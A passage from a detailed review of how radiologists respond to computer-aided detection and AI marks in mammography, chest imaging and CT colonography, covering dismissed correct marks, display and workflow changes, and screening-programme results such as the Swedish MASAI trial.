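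How often the AI is right also depends on the patients. van den Berk, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT*, retrospectively ran AI on 870 emergency scans. At least two of three chest specialists thought that 104 of its 1,862 marks (5.6 percent) were on nodules needing follow-up. The false marks clustered in patients with other serious lung abnormalities, such as pneumonia, so radiologists would see most of them in the scans that already needed the most attention.

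### Polyps that readers saw and called something else

CT colonography scans the bowel with the patient lying on their back and again on their front. The radiologist examines cross-sections and a computer-generated view from inside the bowel. In an early study, the software found polyps that both radiologists had missed, but the radiologists recognised none of its correct marks as polyps, according to AuntMinnie's *Colon CAD finds complementary role with radiologists*. The software made 7.3 marks per patient, 6.8 of them false. The study was tiny, and the report describes three polyps out of nine that only the software had found.

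*CAD-associated Reader Error in CT Colonography* provides better numbers, from 19 readers who examined scans containing 64 polyps that the software had marked correctly. On average, they found 47.7 percent of these polyps without the marks and 54.0 percent with them. This is a net recovery of about 12 percent of the misses, so up to 88 percent of the misses persisted despite a correct mark. The true share is somewhat lower because readers also lost some polyps between the two readings, which reduced the net gain.

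Two experts later examined each polyp and judged the main reason readers had missed it, but they could not decide in three cases. The last column below is derived from the detection rates.

| Main reason for misses | Polyps | Found alone | Found with marks | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken for something else | 32 | 62.3% | 67.8% | 15% |
| Overlooked | 20 | 21.8% | 30.0% | 10% |
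| Measured wrongly | 9 | 36.3% | 43.3% | 11% |

The second row does not show the largest recovery, which suggests that the software's marks did not mainly correct oversights. However, the experts inferred the reason for each miss from the polyp's appearance, so readers may have seen and rejected some of the polyps classed as overlooked.

Eye tracking makes this more plausible. In *Small polyps at endoluminal CT colonography are often seen but ignored*, Plumb, Fanshawe and colleagues showed 42 radiologists 30 videos of the inside of the bowel, each with a polyp and half with CAD. Health Imaging reports that the radiologists tended to notice small polyps and quickly move on, even when the software had marked them. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* describes a related experiment in which marks could also be "a major distractor" for inexperienced readers.

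Readers can attribute a mark to several harmless features of a normal bowel. Eight of the 64 polyps looked like a thickened fold of the bowel wall, and the marks did not help readers find these. They found 23.0 percent without the marks and 20.4 percent with them. Eighteen of the 19 readers missed one flat, 6-millimetre polyp both with and without the marks. Readers can also mistake a polyp for leftover stool, because the contrast agent that patients take to make stool visible can seem to lie inside the polyp.

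Measuring errors can cause a different kind of dismissal, in which a reader agrees with the software that something is a polyp but leaves it out of the report because it seems too small. One polyp measured 4.1 millimetres on a cross-section and 6.1 on a better-chosen three-dimensional view. With a threshold of 6 millimetres, the first measurement would exclude it and the second would not.

Stuart Taylor, Charlotte Robinson and colleagues at University College London looked for features that made dismissal more likely. They pooled 111 correctly marked polyps from three earlier studies with 25 readers, according to AuntMinnie's *Study reveals lesions most likely to be dismissed by VC CAD* (2010). Of these polyps, 86 had been missed by at least one reader working without the software. For 50 of the 86, the software's mark led at least one more reader to report the polyp, and for the other 36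 it did not. Eleven of those 36 polyps were both irregular and at least 10 millimetres across, compared with 3 of the 50.

Readers dismiss some marks on larger polyps, even though these polyps are more likely to matter. HealthExec's *Why do rads often dismiss polyps correctly identified by CAD* reports the researchers' explanation: radiologists find most large polyps unaided, and the rest have irregular or flat shapes that are hard to recognise.

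The way they grouped the polyps may also have contributed. When more readers miss a polyp, there are more chances for one of them to accept the mark. Fewer readers miss large polyps, so large polyps would more often show no gain even if readers treated every mark alike. Only three of ten readers had initially missed one of the examples, an irregular polyp 26 millimetres across.

As in the other organs, less experienced readers benefited more from CAD. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, inexperienced readers' sensitivity for patients with polyps rose from 39.1 to 53.2 percent with CAD, while experienced readers' sensitivity rose from 57.5 to 62.1 percent, which was not statistically significant. De Hoop's residents likewise accepted more correct marks than the radiologists did, and Nishikawa's less experienced readers ignored fewer correct marks than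 the more experienced ones.

### Rarity, false marks and checking on the spot

The abnormalities radiologists look for are more common on lung and colon CT than in breast screening, partly because the lung and colon figures include suspicious nodules and large polyps as well as cancers. The figures also come from different kinds of patients. Van den Berk and colleagues report that 19.7 percent of people had nodules needing follow-up in the first round of the lung screening trial that supplied de Hoop's X-rays. Their own scans came from an emergency trial in which doctors used CT in some months and X-rays in others, and the CT scans revealed many more such nodules. *CT Colonography and Colorectal Carcinoma* cites a trial in which CT colonography found cancer or a large polyp in 93 of 1,277 patients with symptoms.

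| | How common the target is | False marks per examination | How a radiologist can check a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram, older CAD | Cancer: 0.5% | 2 to 3 | Second view, earlier mammograms |
| Chest X-ray, older CAD | Nodule needing follow-up: 0.6% | 2.4 to 5.9 | Side view, earlier X-rays; often needs a CT scan |
| Lung CT | Nodule needing follow-up: 4.5% in emergency patients, 19.7% in screening | 0.6 to 7.4 | Neighbouring slices, three planes |
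| CT colonography | Cancer or large polyp: 7.3% | About 7 | Both body positions, cross-sections and inside view |

The rarity of cancers among the software's marks cannot be the only reason readers dismiss correct ones. In de Hoop's test set, about one mark in ten was on a cancer, versus about one in 500 in breast screening with older CAD. Readers still dismissed 80 percent of the correct marks that could have helped them. None of them had used the software in routine work, so they had not learned to distrust it from years of false alarms.

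The evidence on false marks is mixed. Taylor's team found that the number of false marks on a colon scan did not detectably affect whether readers benefited from a correct mark. But all the scans came from studies of programs that were usually wrong, so the finding doesn't rule out an effect from working with such a program. Newer AI for chest X-rays may provide a better test. Three products in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* made only 0.065 to 0.147 false marks per examination, but that study tested the software alone.

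Checking a mark helps most when it settles what the marked spot is. On a chest X-ray, a suspicious shadow may be a nodule or two overlapping structures, and on CT the radiologist can usually tell which by moving through the slices. That would explain why marks help more with nodules on CT. In the colon, the radiologist can inspect a marked bump from several angles and still not know whether it is a polyp or a thick fold. A faint sign on a mammogram is difficult in much the same way, because the radiologist can see it clearly but cannot tell what it is.

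Comparing the two scans in CT colonography is a useful check, because a real polyp should usually appear on both. In *CT colonography computer aided polyp detection*, readers found more polyps when the software marked them on both scans than on only one, with similar specificity. Taylor's team found that CAD was no more likely to help readers find polyps visible on both scans than those visible on only one. These results are compatible, since software can miss a polyp on one scan even when a person could see it on both.

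## Changes to display, training and workflow

An ordinary mark does little to help a radiologist who has already judged the spot harmless. Researchers have tried changing what the software displays and when, training readers, and having someone else review the flags that a radiologist dismisses. They have tested most of these changes only in experiments. The main exception is extra review of AI flags, which several screening services have used on real patients.

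### Marks that appear only on request

*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski and colleagues, 2010) describes a workstation that showed no marks until the reader asked for them. When a reader clicked on a suspicious place that the software had also flagged, an outline appeared with a score, coloured from yellow for low suspicion to red for high. Readers could not display all the marks at once. The design is meant to correct decision errors. It does not help with search errors, because readers do not click on places they have overlooked.

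Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who could read mammograms judged 120 Dutch cases with and without the system. Forty of the women had a cancerous mass that the original screening had missed. The table gives sensitivity averaged over the recall thresholds at which a reader would wrongly recall up to 10 percent of healthy women. For the last column, a computer took each finding a reader reported and calculated a weighted average of the reader's score and the software's score.

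| | Reading alone | Marks on request | Scores combined by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain was statistically significant, but most of it came from the non-radiologists. The radiologists gained 4.4 percentage points, a little over half of the 7.8 gained when a simple formula was used to weigh the software's scores. This shortfall would fit automation neglect, but most of it comes from one radiologist who did worse with the system than without it.

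The clicks also show why readers miss cancers. On average, readers clicked on or reported all but 5 of the software's 41 correct marks, so they had evidently noticed something at most of the places where the original screening had missed a cancer. But they knew roughly how many of the cases had cancer and searched accordingly. One radiologist clicked on 444 of the 587 places the software had picked out. In routine screening, readers would probably click less and overlook more.

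Half of the 546 false marks never appeared because no reader clicked on their locations. As a result, about 11 percent of the marks readers saw were correct, compared with 7 percent of all available marks. Reading time barely changed, at about 85 seconds per case.

A later experiment compared marks on request with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms twice, once with each display. The set included 63 masses found at screening and 17 cases that screening had missed. Researchers scored how well the readers located cancers while keeping false alarms low. Ordinary marks made no difference to the average score, but marks on request raised it from 0.57 without the software to 0.62, a statistically significant gain.

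This is good evidence that the display matters, though the benefit may have come from the suspicion scores as much as from hiding the marks. Both experiments used sets with a far higher proportion of cancers than routine screening. Samulski and colleagues write that only a large randomised trial in routine screening could establish the effect on sensitivity and recalls. They also suggest that the workstation could help catch oversights by showing the most suspicious marks the reader never clicked on, once the reader has finished.

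### Larger marks for more suspicious places

Varying the size of the mark is a simpler way to convey the software's confidence. The version of ImageChecker studied in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* drew larger marks where it rated cancer as more likely. The table shows how often readers recalled women with small and large marks. For women with cancer, it includes only correct marks.

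| Largest mark | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, small | 17 of 24 (71%) | 14 of 275 (5%) |
| Mass, large | 49 of 52 (94%) | 19 of 197 (10%) |
| Calcifications, small | 11 of 14 (79%) | 2 of 72 (3%) |
| Calcifications, large | 13 of 19 (68%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

Readers dismissed 29 percent of the small correct marks on masses but 6 percent of the large ones. They were about twice as likely to recall a healthy woman if the mark for a mass was large. For calcifications, readers recalled many more healthy women when the marks were large but dismissed no fewer cancers, although these groups were small.

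A larger mark therefore seems to influence readers whether or not it is right. The study cannot prove this, because the software gives larger marks to places that look more like cancer, and readers might have recalled many of those women whatever the size of the mark. Researchers would have to assign mark sizes at random to separate the two effects. The smaller study by Taylor and colleagues has the same problem. Its readers tended not to overrule marks that the software had circled to show high confidence.

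Even if emphasis influences readers, it may be weakest for the cancers they most need help finding. The later a cancer was found, the smaller the software's calcification marks had been on the original mammogram. Small marks could also falsely reassure readers, as low scores might.

### Showing when the software is unreliable

A suspicion score estimates the likelihood of cancer but not the reliability of that estimate. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray study, the AI's confident predictions of no abnormality improved radiologists' performance, while its uncertain predictions worsened it. A display that distinguished reliable predictions from unreliable ones might therefore help radiologists decide how much weight to give each one.

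*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of this idea that Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented in December 2026. Their system sorts mammograms into three zones. Readers can rely on the AI's positive result in one zone and its negative result in another. In the third, the AI's result is uncertain and the system advises readers to use their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95 percent with this guidance, 73.3 percent with standard AI and 61.7 percent without AI.

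The gain is large, but the test was probably small. The three sensitivities equal 57/60, 44/60 and 37/60, so they may come from as few as 60 readings of cancers. Cancer was also very common in the test set. About a third of the mammograms that readers called normal without AI had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in screening.

Neither specificity nor overall accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, differed statistically significantly. A large rise in sensitivity without a clear rise in overall accuracy could mean that the guidance mainly made readers more willing to recall, or that the test was too small to detect an improvement. The results also do not separate cancers that the standard AI marked but readers dismissed from cancers that the AI missed. Bahl said larger reader studies were needed.

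### Showing marks early or late

If the software shows its marks from the start, radiologists don't have to revise a first judgment, but they may search the rest of the image less carefully.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 breast screening radiologists working with and without AI support. With AI, the radiologists looked at the site of the cancer for an average of 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, but their eyes reached it no sooner. The support therefore seems to have helped them more with judging the spot than with finding it. Their gaze also covered about a seventh less of the breast.

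Radiologists missed the cancer in 115 of 900 readings with AI and 165 without. That is 30 percent fewer misses, though chance could explain the difference (p = 0.06). Looking less at the rest of the breast saves effort when the AI is right but is risky when the AI has missed a cancer, as in Taib's experiment.

In the chest X-ray pilot *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, some readers appeared to rely on the software's boxes more than others did. Reading also took longer when the software showed more marks. In Taib's experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, according to AuntMinnie.

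*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* reviews two lung CT studies that compared showing the AI's results from the start with showing them after an unaided reading. Sensitivity for nodules was about 2 percentage points higher when the results came afterward, but reading took longer. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, likewise reports that showing the results from the start is faster and only minimally reduces performance. Changing the timing alone seems unlikely to recover most dismissed marks, at least on CT.

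Breast radiologists seem to prefer seeing AI marks after they have reviewed the images independently. A study of their preferences, described in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch*, estimated the probability of this preference at 92.5 percent. Gommers's team is now comparing immediate display of AI results with display on request, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

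### Feedback on individual cases

If readers dismiss correct marks because they do not know how well the software performs, showing them their mistakes might help. Diederick De Boo and colleagues tested this in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*. Five residents and one experienced radiologist read 140 chest X-rays, 56 of which showed a nodule, in four batches of 35. After each batch, a researcher reviewed every case with the reader, pointing out any nodule, the software's marks and how the reader had responded to them.

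The feedback did not change how often readers dismissed correct marks. The six readers together dismissed 16 in the first two batches and 16 in the last two. They accepted 10 false marks in the first half and 6 in the second, a difference that chance could explain. Their overall accuracy rose slightly, by the same amount with and without the software, so they may have become better at reading X-rays but not at using the marks.

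Of the 32 dismissed marks, 25 were on nodules that were hard to see. Knowing that the software is often right does not help a reader tell a faint nodule from a crossing blood vessel. The training was also short and offered few examples to learn from, because the average reader had dismissed fewer than three correct marks by the halfway point.

Longer training may work better. De Boo and colleagues cite a four-week mammography course after which readers' sensitivity and specificity both improved. After a one-day course in CT colonography, readers found more polyps but also raised more false alarms and took longer. Neither result shows how many dismissed marks the readers would accept after training.

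Training can also teach readers to dismiss marks. Before the British study of mark size, readers spent two months learning to use CAD with practice sets of 75 to 100 cases. The share of cases with cancer was reduced from 25 percent in the first sets to 5 percent in the last so that readers would learn to dismiss marks when cancer was rare. This was sensible preparation for screening, where nearly all marks are false, but it gave readers fewer chances to practise recognising correct marks.

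### Auditing missed cancers

The yearly audit that Nishikawa proposed would give radiologists feedback from real patients. At one missed cancer per 1,000 mammograms, a centre that reads 20,000 a year would miss about 20 cancers. If the software had marked 40 percent of them, as in the Rochester review, radiologists would have about eight dismissed marks to discuss. Eight cases are enough for a teaching session but too few to show whether the dismissal rate falls from year to year.

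An audit of missed cancers alone would also give a misleading picture of the software. In Ciatto and colleagues' test set, the software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers thought radiologists should have seen and 5 of the 20 that showed only minimal signs, but it also marked 73 of the 89 healthy women. A radiologist shown only those 10 cancers would reasonably conclude that the marks deserved much more attention. In a fairer audit, radiologists would see the dismissed cancers mixed with similar-looking false marks and try to tell them apart before learning the answers.

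Neither Ciatto's nor Destounis's team tested whether radiologists who see such cases later accept more correct marks, so the benefit of auditing remains an assumption.

### Giving dismissed flags to another radiologist

Vara's alert prompts the same radiologist to reconsider a normal verdict, whereas a separate reviewer has no earlier verdict to defend. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the large-scale use of such a review in American practices. The first radiologist reads the mammogram with the AI's boxes and its overall level of suspicion. If the AI's score is above a threshold and the radiologist does not recall the woman, a breast imaging specialist reviews the examination. This review targets dismissed flags, because the first radiologist had access to the AI's output before deciding against recall.

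The reviewers examined 16,763 of 208,891 mammograms, or 8 percent. Compared with an earlier period without the AI, cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 women and the recall rate from 10.6 to 11.1 percent, or about five extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

The review's share of the gain is unknown, because the AI also helped the first radiologist. If the review accounted for the whole gain, the reviewers found about 1.2 cancers per 100 mammograms they examined, close to the yield of AI-only flags in the Swedish and German studies, but the true figure is presumably lower. The study also compared two periods rather than randomised groups, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

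A reviewer who agreed with the AI could discuss the case with the first radiologist, but the first radiologist still decided whether to recall the woman. Louis and colleagues do not report how often the first radiologist refused, a figure that would show whether a colleague is more persuasive than the software.

At a Hungarian screening service, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. If both passed it but the AI flagged it, another radiologist reviewed it with the AI's marks and made the final decision. During the pilot, three radiologists looked at every flagged examination before one of them decided. In routine use, one radiologist decided alone.

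| | Pilot at four sites | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Flags reviewed | 1,024 | 1,186 |
| Women recalled | 22 | 48 |
| Cancers found | 13 | 11 |
| False recalls per cancer found | 0.7 | 3.4 |

The review found cancers in real patients whom two radiologists had cleared, and added a modest number of false recalls. Decisions may have been better with three opinions than with one, although the service also raised the AI's threshold between the two periods. The first two radiologists had never seen the AI's output, so they had not dismissed its marks. The counts do not show how many of the flags the reviewers dismissed were cancers.

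A stricter threshold could have avoided most of the reviewing. In a simulation of routine use, it would have reduced the number of mammograms the AI flagged from 1,186 to 457 and still led to the detection of 10 of the 11 extra cancers.

The GEMINI study used the same AI product in Scotland. The ASCO Post's *AI integration in breast cancer screening increases detection rate reduces work burden* reports that extra review of cases where the AI and double reading disagreed found 11 more cancers among 10,889 women. The researchers also simulated other arrangements, and the best of 17 was to replace one of the two human readers with AI and also use AI as a safety net, according to Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. This would have found more cancers and saved work without increasing recalls.

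### Recall without a radiologist's veto

If radiologists and panels cannot recognise some cancers that the software marks, adding another reviewer will not help. A programme could instead recall every woman whose score is high enough. The Swedish MASAI trial came close to this, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Transpara labelled the highest-scoring 1 percent or so of examinations "extra high risk", and readers were instructed to recall all of these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Readers saw each examination's score from the start but looked at the marks only after reading the images without them.

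Readers still dismissed most of the flags. Springer Medicine reports that in the trial's first analysis, readers recalled 189 of the 490 women with an extra-high-risk label (38.6 percent), and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Either most of the flags were obvious false positives, or readers interpreted that exception broadly.

If readers had recalled all 490 women, the recall rate in the AI group would have risen from 2.2 to 2.9 percent. At least 28 percent of the 490 had cancer, but the 136 known cancers were all among women the readers had already recalled. The benefit of removing the veto therefore depends on how many of the 301 women they did not recall had cancer. If about ten did, the extra recalls would have been as productive as those the ScreenTrustCAD panel made when only one radiologist had flagged the woman.

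*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group over the whole trial. False recalls were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Besides the instruction to recall, the AI group had marks, and the software chose which examinations needed two readers. The trial therefore cannot show how much the instruction contributed, or whether readers would have dismissed more flags without it.

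*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* reports an Australian simulation in which using AI as the second reader, or letting it decide alone in the cases where it was most confident, would have raised sensitivity by 1.9 to 2.5 percent without lowering specificity. The simulation also suggested that automation bias would help a radiologist who reads alone but harm programmes with several readers, which depend on independent opinions.

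If a woman is recalled on her score alone and the software has marked the wrong place, follow-up tests that concentrate on that place may miss the cancer again. The ScreenTrustMRI trial avoided this problem by using MRI, which covers the whole breast, but for each woman whose scan found cancer, about 15 others had a scan that found none.

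## Effect on cancers found by whole screening programmes

A dismissed mark harms a woman only if acting on it would have led to earlier and more effective treatment. It is very difficult to trace the effect of a single dismissal on treatment, so researchers have compared large groups of women screened with and without the software. They count the cancers found, the women recalled and, in the best study so far, the interval cancers.

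### Three large US studies of older CAD

The main US evidence comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammogram records to cancer registries. Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first study in 2007. It covered 1998 to 2002 and included 43 facilities, seven of which began using ImageChecker during that time. Constance Lehman and colleagues followed in 2015 with a study of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without.

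| | Fenton, seven facilities: before CAD | After CAD | Lehman: without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Invasive | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| In situ | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

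At the seven facilities in Fenton's study, recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by a fifth, but radiologists found almost no more cancers. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. In Lehman's study, recall and cancer detection rates hardly differed between the two groups.

In both studies, radiologists using CAD found more in situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and slightly fewer invasive ones. Only the in situ increase in Lehman's study was statistically significant. The software could plausibly have caused that increase, because older CAD was best at marking calcifications, the usual sign of in situ cancer.

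Fenton's team published a larger study of film mammograms in 2011, covering 1.6 million examinations at 90 facilities. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* reports that specificity was again lower with CAD and sensitivity was not significantly higher. Invasive cancers were no smaller or less advanced when radiologists used the software.

By then CAD was routine in the United States, where Medicare had increased its payment for it in 2002. Lehman and colleagues estimated that it cost more than $400 million a year.

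### Ignored marks, little room for improvement, or a weaker first look

Radiologists may have ignored the marks, the software may have had little to add, or radiologists may have searched less carefully because they expected the software to help.

If radiologists had ignored the marks, screening results should not have changed. That roughly fits Lehman's results but not Fenton's first study, where recalls rose by about 31 per 1,000 mammograms. With two false marks per mammogram, acting on only about 1.5 percent of them would produce that rise, and the eight radiologists in Nishikawa's experiment acted on false marks at a similar rate.

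The best evidence that radiologists disregarded marks comes from a reader study by Elodia Cole and colleagues, which Yee describes in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*. The study used images from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST). Fourteen radiologists read 300 cases, half of them cancers, first alone and then with iCAD's SecondLook. Another 15 did the same with a different set of 300 cases and a version of ImageChecker.

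| | SecondLook | ImageChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Software's own sensitivity | 75% | 73% |
| Readers' sensitivity, alone | 49% | 51% |
| Readers' sensitivity, with CAD | 51% | 53% |
| Readers' specificity, alone | 89% | 87% |
| Readers' specificity, with CAD | 87% | 86% |
| Cases in which readers kept their rating | 97.6% | 98% |

None of the average changes was statistically significant. SecondLook marked 75 of every 100 cancers and the average reader found 49 without it, so it marked at least 26 that the reader missed. Yet readers' sensitivity rose by only two points. They could have found more than two extra cancers per 100 and lost others, but they changed their ratings too rarely for this to make much difference. If the software's sensitivity counts only marks in the right place, readers dismissed well over 80 percent of the correct marks on cancers they had missed.

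Eight of the 29 readers did improve significantly. In this study, unlike several others, the less experienced readers did not benefit more.

Evidence also supports the second explanation, that the software had little to add. Before Fenton's seven facilities adopted CAD, about one woman in 1,000 had a cancer that the radiologist missed and that was found within a year. Software like that in Nishikawa's experiment would mark about 40 percent of such cancers, or 77 percent at the rate in Burhenne's study. If radiologists had accepted all those marks, detection would have risen from 4.15 per 1,000 to between about 4.6 and 4.9.

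In Fenton's first study, the confidence interval for the detection rate after the facilities adopted CAD ran from 3.5 to 5.0, so the study could not have distinguished perfect use of the software from no use at all. Only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton and colleagues calculated that reliably measuring the effect on sensitivity would require about 750,000 mammograms.

Lehman's study came much closer to that size, and its results are harder to explain by a lack of room for improvement. If the software marked 40 percent of missed cancers and radiologists accepted 30 percent of those marks, sensitivity should have risen from 87.3 percent to about 88.8 percent. It was 85.3 percent with CAD, and the confidence interval for the adjusted comparison narrowly excludes even that small gain.

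Radiologists may look less carefully at first when they use CAD, which could explain the shortfall. Lehman and colleagues compared the performance of 107 radiologists on mammograms they had read with CAD and on others they had read without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without it. Automation bias would produce this pattern if radiologists took an unmarked image as reassurance.

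But these radiologists read most of their mammograms with CAD, and those they read without it often came from different women at other sites. Their specificity was also about one percentage point higher with CAD, so they may have used a higher threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal when they had it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result.

Radiologists may also have used the software differently in practice than in trials. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Fenton's team thought radiologists in practice might follow the instructions less strictly. It also reports that many radiologists rejected the 2007 study's conclusions, but that prominent critics shared the concern about misuse. None of the three US studies recorded what radiologists concluded before looking at the marks, so they cannot show how much each explanation contributed.

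### Why useful software may leave the detection rate unchanged

At a conference in 2011, Nishikawa argued that comparing detection rates before and after a facility adopts CAD is the wrong test. AuntMinnie reports his hypothetical example, in which 100 new cancers become detectable each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but find all 20 at the next screening. CAD then halves the number missed.

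| | New cancers | Left from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Each later year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The number of cancers found rises for one year and then returns to 100, although radiologists now miss half as many, because in the long run a programme cannot find more cancers than develop. The benefit is that it finds ten of them a year earlier.

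The same problem affects sensitivity in these studies, which counted a cancer as missed only if it was found within a year or before the next screening. In Nishikawa's example, the next screening finds every missed cancer, so measured sensitivity could be 100 percent both before and after the facility adopts CAD.

Nishikawa recommended looking at the size and stage of the cancers instead of the detection rate. Fenton's 2011 study did this and found no improvement, which is stronger evidence against the older software than the unchanged rate.

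Other researchers had each radiologist record an assessment before and after seeing the marks. Nishikawa calculated that, across seven such studies, CAD raised cancer detection by 9.3 percent and recalls by 12.4 percent. These figures are very close to those from his own experiment, in which readers dismissed 71 percent of the correct marks that could have helped them. An average gain of about 9 percent can therefore occur even when readers dismiss most such marks.

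This design has its own biases. Careless first readings may have inflated the Texas results. Radiologists who know that researchers will publish their misses may also read with unusual care, which leaves less for the software to find. Nishikawa praised Gilbert's team for withholding the software's output in a small share of cases, so readers could not count on it to catch what they missed.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

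*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the main results of CADET II, which compared double reading with reading by a single reader using CAD. The study included 31,057 women at three English centres, most of whom had their mammograms read both ways. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and a single reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4 percent with double reading and 3.9 percent with CAD. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that programmes using CAD should add arbitration to keep recalls low.

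Older CAD did much better in this trial than in the US studies, but the trial had no group in which one reader worked without the software. AuntMinnie reports that a second reader typically increases the number of cancers found by 4 to 14 percent. CAD may have increased it by about as much, provided the trial's readers were no better than average.

Although their totals were nearly equal, the two methods found partly different cancers. Double reading found 29 that single reading with CAD missed, and missed 28 that single reading with CAD found. If the reader using CAD had accepted the 16 or so correct marks they dismissed, single reading with CAD would have found about 214 cancers, clearly more than double reading. Dismissing those marks meant missing roughly 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women. This figure excludes any marked cancers that both methods missed, because the 227 include only cancers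 that at least one method found.

### Programmes using current AI

In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues report that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rate was slightly lower, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

Those detection rates come from a statistical model. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the adjustment roughly doubled the difference. The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists switched viewers after reading the examinations tagged as normal, which left more suspicious examinations in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal.

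Several checks supported the result, including one with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect and had almost none. Unlike random assignment, however, the adjustment cannot rule out that radiologists chose when to use the AI for reasons the model did not include.

The 204 cancers found after accepted alerts come to 0.8 per 1,000 women. This is close to the estimated gain of 1.0 and gives it some independent support, although the second reader might have found some of these cancers anyway.

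Nishikawa's example suggests that PRAIM's gain in cancers found could shrink when the same women return. PRAIM lasted 20 months and Germany invites women for screening every two years, so nearly every woman appears only once. The extra cancers may include many that the next round would have found.

In Denmark, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after a screening programme introduced AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth.

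In the United States, Matthew McCabe and colleagues studied 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 with AI, and their recall rate rose from 9.06 to 10.4 percent. The specialists' detection rate, 4.76 per 1,000 with AI, did not change significantly.

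The general radiologists therefore found one extra cancer for every 11 extra recalls, compared with Fenton's estimate of one for every 157 with older CAD. Some recalls with AI may have replaced others that were less likely to find cancer, but the improvement is still very large.

General radiologists probably gained more because they had missed more cancers that the software could mark. They also had help from specialists, who reviewed dismissed flags, as in the American practices that Louis and colleagues studied. Hall does not separate the cancers recovered by this review from those the general radiologists found with the AI's marks. Hall's account also does not establish that specialists handled correct marks badly, since they may have had few missed cancers to recover. McCabe's team had no data on interval cancers.

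*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of such studies. In five non-randomised studies, detection was 22 percent higher with AI (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 37 percent). In three trials that randomised women or read each mammogram both with and without AI, detection was 13 percent higher, with an interval from 17 percent lower to 55 percent higher. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that confounding would produce larger gains in the non-randomised studies, but the difference between the two estimates is too uncertain to establish that it did.

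### The randomised trial in Sweden

MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
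| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in interval cancers was not. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that test.

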